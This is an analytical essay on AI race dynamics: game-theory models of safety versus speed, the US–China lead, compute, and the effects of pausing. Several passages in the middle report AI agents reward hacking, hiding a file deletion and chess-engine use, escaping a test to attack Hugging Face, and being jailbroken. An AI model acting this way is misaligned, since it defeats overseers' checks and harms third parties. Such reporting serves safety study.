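Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

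s × e/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams and more enmity therefore both mean less safety. If µ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking in deciding who wins, and teams take more precautions. With µ set at 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
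|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak may take more risks to move faster, and teams that know they are closely matched each cut precautions to get ahead. But with µ at 1, two teams and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42% if both teams know both capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own. Better information could also help in two situations from later work that *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites. A developer that overestimates its rival spends too much on speed, and one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

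When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead. A second-placed team that trails by Δ can win only by accepting a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. This isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety is Δ/e or lower, where e is the enmity between the teams. So at full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster.

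Carlsmith calls this kind of one-sided delay "burning a lead", because the developer uses up its lead on safety work without falling behind. He contrasts it with dropping out, where a developer slows down even though others will overtake it. A developer that drops out can still do safety research for everyone and may reduce the pressure on others, but whoever stays in the race remains dangerous. Burning a lead avoids that problem only while the lead lasts, and developers may race each other to get one.

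Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams fear disaster equally. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets teams differ in how much they want to win. Each team decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, but if any team loosens them past an unknown point, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

The player with the loosest restrictions therefore sets the risk for everyone. A more careful player is less likely to win and doesn't reduce that risk, so it does better by loosening its own restrictions to match. In equilibrium all players are equally reckless, and their recklessness depends only on the player that most wants to win. Only a player who would accept no risk at all for the sake of victory has no reason to match the most reckless one. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, at first took this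 position, thinking it better to accept Nazi "slavery" than to risk igniting the atmosphere.

This result is bleak for careful developers, but it depends on the assumption that a second reckless AI adds no danger. If each system could fail separately, as in Carlsmith's variation, a careful developer that copied its reckless rival would make a catastrophe more likely.

### How many competitors?

Polborn finds that two rivals are usually the worst case if players value winning much less than they fear catastrophe. With more competitors, a slightly stronger AI is less likely to decide who wins. The benefit of loosening restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five.

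A later model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), gives the opposite result. Firms in this model divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom. The results differ because the earlier model is about how powerful to make an AI that will compete with others, while this one is about who gets to AGI first. Neither result is a safe basis for merging AI companies or breaking them up.

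Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose that any winner has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1 to everyone and a 40% chance of gaining a prize worth 1 to itself. Winning is then worth −0.2 on average, but losing is worth −0.6, because the loser faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that firms may as well take part and hope to win. This could help explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology.

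Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer in this model. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Restricting computing power in a concentrated industry could therefore make AGI less safe. Above the critical number of firms, the effect of extra resources on safety reverses.

According to UChicago Harris, the model implies that a firm that commits to going slower and spending more on safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, contrary to the usual fear that restraint only lets others pull ahead. But the competitors have to believe the commitment and be worried about doom themselves.

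### Can firms see each other stop?

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said when asked that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, his counterpart at Anthropic, agreed, but said it would be very hard to have an enforceable agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and examines why coordination is hard.

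In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the danger depends on how advanced the leader's technology is. The danger ends once both firms have stopped, so the model contains only step risk.

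If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the leading firm goes at least as far as a monopolist would. It goes no further than the point at which it would stop even if its rival stood still, which is when continuing would be most tempting. A firm can stop safely at that point because its rival will see that it has stopped and have no reason to continue.

Perfect visibility ends the race, but it may end so late that the chance of disaster is still high. In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology. Under the paper's illustrative values, if firms always split the prize equally, they stop after 1.0 units of time, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. If a better AI wins a larger share, they stop after 1.9 to 3.5 units, with a 44% to 78% chance of disaster.

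The outcome is worse when each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. The first firm to stop makes no further progress while its rival keeps gaining and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, though there are still equilibria in which both firms stop. If the delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each prefers to stop second, so they go somewhat past the limit.

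Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust by having each firm think its rival may be a type that never stops. In their main example, a race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. The next table gives the value of each plan, as a multiple of current profits, when a firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational.

| Average time to notice a stop | Stop now, when a rational rival would too | Wait to see a rational rival stop now | Stop first, when a rational rival waits to see it | Race forever |
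|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When detection is slow, stopping together is slightly better than waiting for proof that the other firm has stopped, so two rational firms can both stop at once. When detection takes one unit of time, a firm loses less by waiting, so waiting becomes more attractive. Each firm wants the other to stop, but neither wants to go first because stopping first is worse than racing forever, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. At half a unit, detection is fast enough that stopping first is better than racing forever, and cooperation becomes possible again.

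Improving monitoring can thus end cooperation before further improvement restores it. Even at half a unit, the probability that two rational firms race forever could be as high as about 90%. That limit would fall to 24% if each firm thought its rival 15% likely to be rational. If each put that chance below about 5%, detection would not prevent a race, however fast it was.

These percentages are low because a lasting stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race in this example, and they are not forecasts of how much trust real companies need. In the model, both firms also have the same view of the danger and care only about their own lost profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats the harm a developer's risk does to others as a source of pressure to race, separate from impatience and the contest for the prize. Firms that cared about the public would find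 it easier to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the results change if AI stays dangerous after development stops. Firms then compare the extra profit with the extra danger, and the danger they already face can make them more reckless because they have less to lose.

In their follow-up, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow firms to pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady speed. They assume that danger arises only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Of their two main strategies, racing and "pacing", only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, both are in a middle range, and only pacing is when the danger is high. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing.

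A careful leader might do something like pacing, in which it advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The rival keeps racing until it draws level. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced systems, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

### When one developer really is safer

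In most of these models, no developer is better at safety than any other. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger depends on how far the leader has got, whoever the leader is, and in *Racing to the Precipice*, every team can gain the same safety by giving up the same amount of speed. Such models therefore can't be used to test the central claim of the rivalry argument, that the world would be safer if a particular developer won.

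The total-risk sum from the two-clock model weights the risk from each developer's AI by that developer's chance of winning. Racing raises the careful developer's chance, but it may also make both AIs more dangerous. In this invented example, the careful developer's AI starts out with half the risk of its rival's.

| Careful developer's choice | Chance it wins | Risk if it wins | Risk if the rival wins | Total risk |
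|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own pace | 30% | 30% | 60% | 51% |
| Races without losing any care | 50% | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Races and becomes a little less careful | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Races and becomes much less careful | 50% | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Races a little less carefully, and the rival cuts corners too | 50% | 40% | 70% | 55% |

Racing reduces total risk if the careful developer can keep its safety standards. But if it gives up a third of its safety advantage to become 20 percentage points more likely to win, total risk barely falls. If it gives up half, or gives up a third and also provokes its rival into cutting corners, total risk rises. Whether racing helps therefore depends on how close the rivals are and how much they actually differ in care.

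The models also work poorly for a rival that doesn't believe in the danger. Carlsmith notes that such a rival fits neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose it thinks the risk of extinction is 2% whatever anyone does, and has the same preferences as in the earlier example. If you hold back, it values rushing at 0.98 and waiting at 0.74. If you rush, it values rushing at 0.74 and waiting at 0.49. It will rush either way, and it has no reason to want a mutual pause, which would only postpone the benefits it expects.

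Changing such a rival's mind about the danger might persuade it to hold back, but showing it that you can be trusted won't help, because it isn't racing out of fear of you. If it came to believe that rushing alone carried a 35% risk of extinction and that waiting together would cut this to 10%, it would value rushing at 0.65 and waiting at 0.68, and would hold back as long as you did.

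## How close behind are the rivals, and how much less careful?

In the last table, racing lowered the total risk only because the rival was a serious contender whose AI was much more dangerous. Whether today's developers fit that description is partly a factual question. On the evidence so far, the leading companies don't clearly differ in how careful they are, and the developers that look less careful are further behind.

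### Measuring the lead

Most estimates put Chinese developers several months behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of model capability. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of this index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the current American lead at about four to eight months, and in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts it at six to nine.

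These figures are less exact than they sound. Companies improve their public models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to measure the gap despite this. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. The gap is three months if measured from the July model, which the Chinese model hasn't matched, or nine months if measured from the January model, which it has passed. The third method, which scaling01 prefers, is to draw a straight line through the American scores. The line reaches 105 in April, which makes the gap six months.

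According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the scores of the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. Even a small difference in scores can represent months of work, especially on tests where the best models already get nearly everything right.

Public scores also leave out models that a company withholds from the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes how Anthropic at first gave only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model because it feared that the model's hacking abilities would spread.

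American companies are much closer to one another. Since April 2024, OpenAI has ranged from 1.6 months ahead of the trend line of Epoch AI's index to 5.7 months behind it, and Google DeepMind from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 months behind. Elon Musk's xAI has been 1 to 11.5 months behind. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

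So the rivalry argument is right that if a single company stopped, a rival would soon overtake it, probably another American company. A Chinese developer would take the lead only if all the American companies stopped, and it would need longer.

### What happens when the leader stops

The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted AI development, China would take about a year to catch up, even though it is only four to eight months behind. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and from using algorithms that Americans discovered, so it would slow down once there was nothing new to copy.

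Together, the two estimates imply how much the follower gains from copying the leader. A follower that needs 12 months to cover four to eight months' worth of progress is moving at between a third and two-thirds of its usual speed. In the middle of that range, the follower is six months behind and moves at half speed without the leader to copy. If the leader halts, the follower would then take 12 months to draw level, rather than the six it would take at its usual speed.

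A partial slowdown gives the same amount of extra time, spread over a longer period. Suppose the leader runs at half speed, and the half of the follower's progress that depends on copying slows in proportion. The follower then moves at three-quarters of its usual speed and closes the six-month gap by a quarter of a month each month, so it catches up after 24 months. In that time the leader makes 12 months' worth of progress, so it again gains a year.

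The AI Futures Project doesn't show how it arrived at its figure of one year, and uncertainty about the gap makes it uncertain how long the leader can wait. If the follower moves at half speed, a seven-month gap gives the leader 14 months. If the gap is really four months, the leader has only eight, and would lose its lead if it stopped for a year as planned. The project suggests that the leader could speed up again when it saw the follower getting close, but the leader would have to notice in time.

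Copying also makes racing less useful. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a finished model or the algorithms behind it, because much of the lead could disappear overnight. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a state's spies, so if one of them sprinted to superhuman AI, China might have it almost immediately afterward. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

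This is the argument for using a lead to slow down, applied to a country. The project estimates, only as an example, that a slower pace could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% if the United States stays ahead of China throughout. It also hopes that China would follow an American slowdown out of concern for its own safety. Hal Brands is less willing to rely on that. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, he warns that an American government considering a pause must "get serious about ensuring reciprocal Chinese restraint".

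A single company has much less room to delay. Its American rivals are often only weeks or a few months behind, and they copy less of their progress from it because they do their own frontier research.

### The advantage in chips

Parrack argues that the real American advantage is a larger stock of chips. A six-month lead disappears once the leader has waited six months, but the chips are still there afterwards. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and Wang says about seven times.

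Doubling a laboratory's chips less than doubles its research speed, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5) when their AI is equally good. If the American laboratory used up its entire lead on safety, it could then keep level with its rival using about 29% of its computing power (1/3.5), leaving the rest for safety, security and customers.

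Estimates of Chinese computing power rely partly on indirect evidence. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite photographs to identify the cooling units outside and on top of its buildings. The type, size and number of the units show how much heat they can remove, and so how much power the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Moving fans and a cloud of water vapour suggested that some of the buildings were running.

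Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside the three working buildings, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, had about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page now lists 1,475,000 H100-equivalents for that site, which would put Horinger between 2% and 10% of its size.

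The gap is unlikely to close soon, because American export controls limit what Huawei can make. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

National totals may be the wrong comparison, though. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips in one laboratory to match the leading American training runs. It judged that China could already match a run on about 100,000 chips and might keep up as American companies moved to 300,000 or 500,000. Colossus 2 is now well past that range, but several companies share it, including its owner and Anthropic, so no single developer has all of it for one model.

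Even if China pooled all its computing power, it would probably have less than each of its main rivals. If the United States has nine times as much as China and divides it equally among four companies, each company has 2.25 times China's total. This is only a rough check, because the division isn't equal and companies need many of their chips to serve customers. But it suggests that China has a better chance of taking the lead by stealing or copying models than by relying on its own chips.

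Anthropic warns strongly about China leading in AI, but it also describes the democracies' lead in computing power as "substantial" and says their task now is largely "to avoid squandering" it. A substantial lead slightly weakens the argument that nobody can safely wait, although Anthropic could reply that a pause is one way of squandering the lead.

Being careful need not cause much delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the safety rules that campaigners actually propose would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. A full pause would have a much larger effect, but the essay points out that most of its supporters want China to pause too.

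### Comparing how careful developers are

The second half of the premise is that rivals are less careful. One way to check this is to test how their models behave. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, publishes results for many developers on the same benchmarks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

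The benchmark most relevant to losing control of AI measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan tested each model on 25 such scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times.

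| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

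Cheating rates vary enormously, which gives the rivalry argument some support. If OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped and xAI or the makers of open-weight models took over, the leading AI would probably cheat much more often. But if only Anthropic stopped, OpenAI or Google would most likely take the lead. OpenAI's newest models cheat less than Anthropic's, although the difference is uncertain because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

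Models from the same company also differ a lot. One Google model has the worst result in the table, while another beats an Anthropic model released earlier in the year. Care, at least as this test measures it, seems to depend on the model and how recently the company trained it, so it is risky to label whole companies careful or careless.

The order changes on other tests. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads while working. On requests for help with biological weapons, a single attempt to get round the safeguards worked 2.9% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt were independent, 20 attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time on the first model and 72% of the time on the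 second.

Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It is still more independent than a company reporting on its own models.

### From cheating rates to catastrophe

A good test score guarantees little about how safe a developer is. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the scoring system. Agents escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to Parrack. This was one of the year's worst safety failures, and it came five months before OpenAI had the best cheating score in December. OpenAI's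 newer models, which were not involved, may be better. But such a failure also depends on how well a company isolates and watches its agents, which Gray Swan's test of models doesn't measure.

Scale matters too, because even at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, 1,200 agents that each did one such task would cheat about ten times. That may be tolerable in ordinary software, but a single case of cheating by a superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

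Other testers have found that models from the best-scoring companies still misbehave. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. The five models in its cybersecurity tests all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation also found agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions online.

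Reward-hacking rates can change a lot with the wording of a task. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which researchers told OpenAI's Astra that they were testing its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never mentioned this in its final answer. Hoang thought that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. When he added a definition requiring its decisions to come from its own thinking, Astra used the program in none of five attempts, and lost. Some of what looks like cheating may therefore be misunderstanding, although hiding the program is still a bad sign.

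Even deciding whether a model cheated is difficult. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants known shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This makes the count of cheating more reliable, but it doesn't make the tasks any more like a takeover.

Cheating rates, like the scores for safety research, don't convert into a chance of catastrophe. A model that cheats ten times as often isn't ten times as likely to kill everyone. Many developers now also share information with METR, an independent nonprofit, for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Anthropic has given METR employee-level access. But the AI Futures Project notes that the report contains no numerical estimates of risk.

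### What companies have promised

Several developers once promised to stop if their AI became too dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders reminds them of this in a letter reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, whenever it couldn't follow its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing an AI that reached its critical risk threshold if it couldn't reduce the danger. OpenAI said that year that it would "halt further development" at a critical level of capability until strong safeguards were in place. As Sanders quotes them, none of these promises depends on what rivals do.

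By 2026 the heads of leading companies were talking mostly about pausing together. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Hassabis and Amodei favoured a pause that every competitor would join. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone, arguing in its scaling policy that doing so would let the least careful developers set the pace and leave Anthropic unable to do safety research.

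Anthropic made the same distinction in its June report *When AI Builds Itself*. It warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, and called for leading laboratories to slow down or pause. But it said a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less, and that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with a way to check that they had. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for preparations for a joint slowdown.

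The case for Anthropic's position depends on who would replace the company. In an invented example, a careful developer has a 40% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if it does. A close rival also has a 40% chance, with a 35% risk. A more distant and careless one has a 20% chance, with a 60% risk. The total risk is 38%. If the careful developer drops out and its 40% chance goes entirely to the close rival, the total rises only to 40%. If the two rivals split that 40% in proportion to their own chances, the total rises to 43%.

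The careful developer might make up for this with its research. If it spent the pause on safety work that cut everyone else's risk by a tenth, the total would fall to 36% in the first case and 39% in the second. So Anthropic's claim that pausing would end its safety research matters more than its claim about who would set the pace. A paused developer could keep selling and studying its existing models for a while, but its customers would eventually leave for better ones, and its researchers would have only old systems to study. The claim about research therefore becomes more convincing the longer the pause lasts.

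A little evidence suggests that a leading company can lose some time without dropping out of the race. Parrack says that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The company had still released new frontier models by mid-November. OpenAI stopped because of accidents more than by choice, and its rivals had incidents of their own, so this isn't a clean test.

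Anthropic's critics doubt its motives. Three days before its June report, the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and five days after the report it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", according to Fudan University's account. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that Anthropic wanted the government to protect its market position. Analysts noted that a pause would make it harder for new competitors to enter.

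The timing is weak evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere. A company that believed a lone pause was useless would keep releasing models while calling for a joint pause, and so would a company that only wanted to look responsible. A precise promise would be better evidence. Anthropic could state in advance which rivals would have to stop before it did, and what proof it would accept that they had. Its current promise applies only once it is confident that others are doing the same, so Anthropic decides when that condition is met.

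Other critics think the danger is already high enough to justify stopping even if rivals don't. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued after the Hugging Face attack that it was no longer rational for anyone at a frontier laboratory to work on capability research. He denied that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, because each person or laboratory that stops makes it easier for the next one to stop. He accepted that this depends on how dangerous the situation is, and that agreements between companies or governments would be much better, but thought they might take too long. thezvi didn't agree that the danger was that high yet, though he was "a lot less confident" of this than he had been two weeks before.

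## Does a pause lead to a faster jump afterwards?

If every leading company stopped at once, none would lose its place to a rival, but ending the pause might still cause problems because of an overhang, meaning computing power or methods that had piled up unused. If companies stop large training runs while chips and methods keep improving, the first run afterwards could produce a model far more capable than any before it, and nobody would have experience with the levels of capability in between.

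Suppose today's best model took one unit of computing power to train, and the amount available doubles every six months. Without a pause, developers could train a two-unit model in six months, a four-unit model in a year and a 16-unit model in two years. After a one-year pause, the first new model could use four units straight away, and after a two-year pause it could use 16. A flaw that would have shown up in a mild form in the two-unit model might first appear in the 16-unit one.

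The two-year pause may also delay dangerous models by less than two years. Suppose models become dangerous at 64 units, which is three years away without a pause. If developers use all 16 units as soon as the pause ends, they still reach 64 units in three years. If they instead start again from one unit at the old pace, they get there after five years. If models become dangerous at eight units, which is 18 months away without a pause, the pause delays the danger by six months, but developers then jump straight past that level to 16 units.

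*Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that people use "overhang" to support several different claims, including that a pause does harm overall and that it only helps less than one might think. The 64-unit example supports the weaker claim. To show harm overall, one would also have to show that the missing steps matter more than two extra years of safety research. Suppose the climb to 16 units carries an 8% risk of catastrophe if developers take it step by step, and 16% if they take it in one leap. The pause would then leave the risk unchanged if two years of safety research halved the risk of the leap.

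Chips are only one source of overhang. Researchers may also find better training methods that nobody is allowed to try in a large run, which creates an algorithmic overhang. Companies can also stockpile data and tools. The AI Futures Project warns that they might use a pause to generate training data for later, while their engineers keep making models cheaper to run. Gains from chips and training methods multiply, so if chips supply four times as much computing power and better methods make each unit three times as effective, the first run after the pause has 12 times as much effective computing power. Better algorithms are also harder for inspectors to monitor than chips, because an algorithm may be only a few pages of notes.

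### The case for starting early

In 2023 OpenAI used the overhang argument to support building AGI soon. Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at the company thought the safest combination was an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff, meaning a slow rise from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. If AGI came early, there would be less spare computing power for it to expand into, and a slow takeoff would give people time to learn from experience how to make it safe. He also thought an early date would make coordination easier.

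According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, this argument assumes that a slow takeoff is safer and that it is more likely if AGI comes soon. The essay describes it as plausible that the overhang of spare computing power is smaller now than it will be later, because new chip technology, a surge in funding or a moratorium on large training runs could suddenly increase it. Even if both assumptions are true, building AGI early could still be a mistake if the years lost beforehand were worth more than the time gained during the takeoff.

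The argument also assumes that the supply of chips grows independently of what AI companies do. That now looks wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a yearly rate about 90 times as high. Early success persuaded investors and customers to pay for far more chips than they would otherwise have bought. Hurrying may have used up the 2023 overhang, but it also helped pay for a much larger stock of computing power.

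AI progress without a pause hasn't been slow or steady either. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. AP (2026) reported in November that METR had found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

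People disagree about why AI progress has sped up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Fortune (2026) reports some supporting evidence from OpenAI, where the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August and AI agents now do much of the troubleshooting. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist suggests instead that OpenAI and Anthropic may each have sped up when they adopted reinforcement learning on a large scale. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Under either explanation, progress accelerated while companies were buying all the chips they could get, so avoiding a pause doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff.

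The 2023 argument against a pause held up better on the value of learning from experience. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". According to The Decoder, OpenAI similarly came to see AGI as a continuous process and to base its safety work on experience with existing systems.

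But this argument supports past progress more than further progress. If today's models can teach researchers so much, they have good reason to study them for longer before anyone builds the next ones. Amodei draws that conclusion himself and believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Altman has moved somewhat in this direction. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its own model training, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him: "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

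Yudkowsky and Soares never accepted the case for starting early. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "a pretty bad argument" and says that racing ahead would be suicidal because alignment is so far from being solved. If they are right about alignment, a slow takeoff would give people more time to study the problem, but they still couldn't solve it.

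### What continues during a pause

Nobody has stopped frontier training everywhere for a year and then restarted it, so the size of the jump can only be estimated. For hardware, Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate, grew 4.6-fold.

Algorithms may matter more. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that, because algorithms improve, developers need only about a sixth as much computing power to reach the same level of capability a year later. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also attributes most progress to algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including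 some that advanced the frontier.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, by contrast, calls growth in computing power "the key to AI progress". The two views are closer than they sound, because Kaplan also thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research. Companies use a lot of it on experiments to find better algorithms.

The next table shows how much effective computing power the first run after a pause could have, compared with the last run before it.

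| What grows during the pause | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that doubles every six months | 4 times | 16 times |
| Computing capacity at Epoch AI's rate | 2.6 times | 7 times |
| Algorithms at Ho and colleagues' rate | 6 times | 36 times |
| Epoch AI's and Ho and colleagues' rates together | 16 times | 243 times |
| The same, if the pause cuts experiments to a tenth | 5 times | 21 times |

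The 243-fold jump assumes that algorithms improve as fast during a pause as before it. That would be plausible if the pause stopped only the largest training runs and researchers could still run all their usual experiments. The bottom row uses Parrack's rough rule that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. With a tenth of the computing power for experiments, researchers would work at about a third of their usual speed, and algorithms would improve only 1.8-fold a year. So the size of the jump depends heavily on whether the pause also limits experiments.

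The price of running AI would probably keep falling too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. Other estimates, cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

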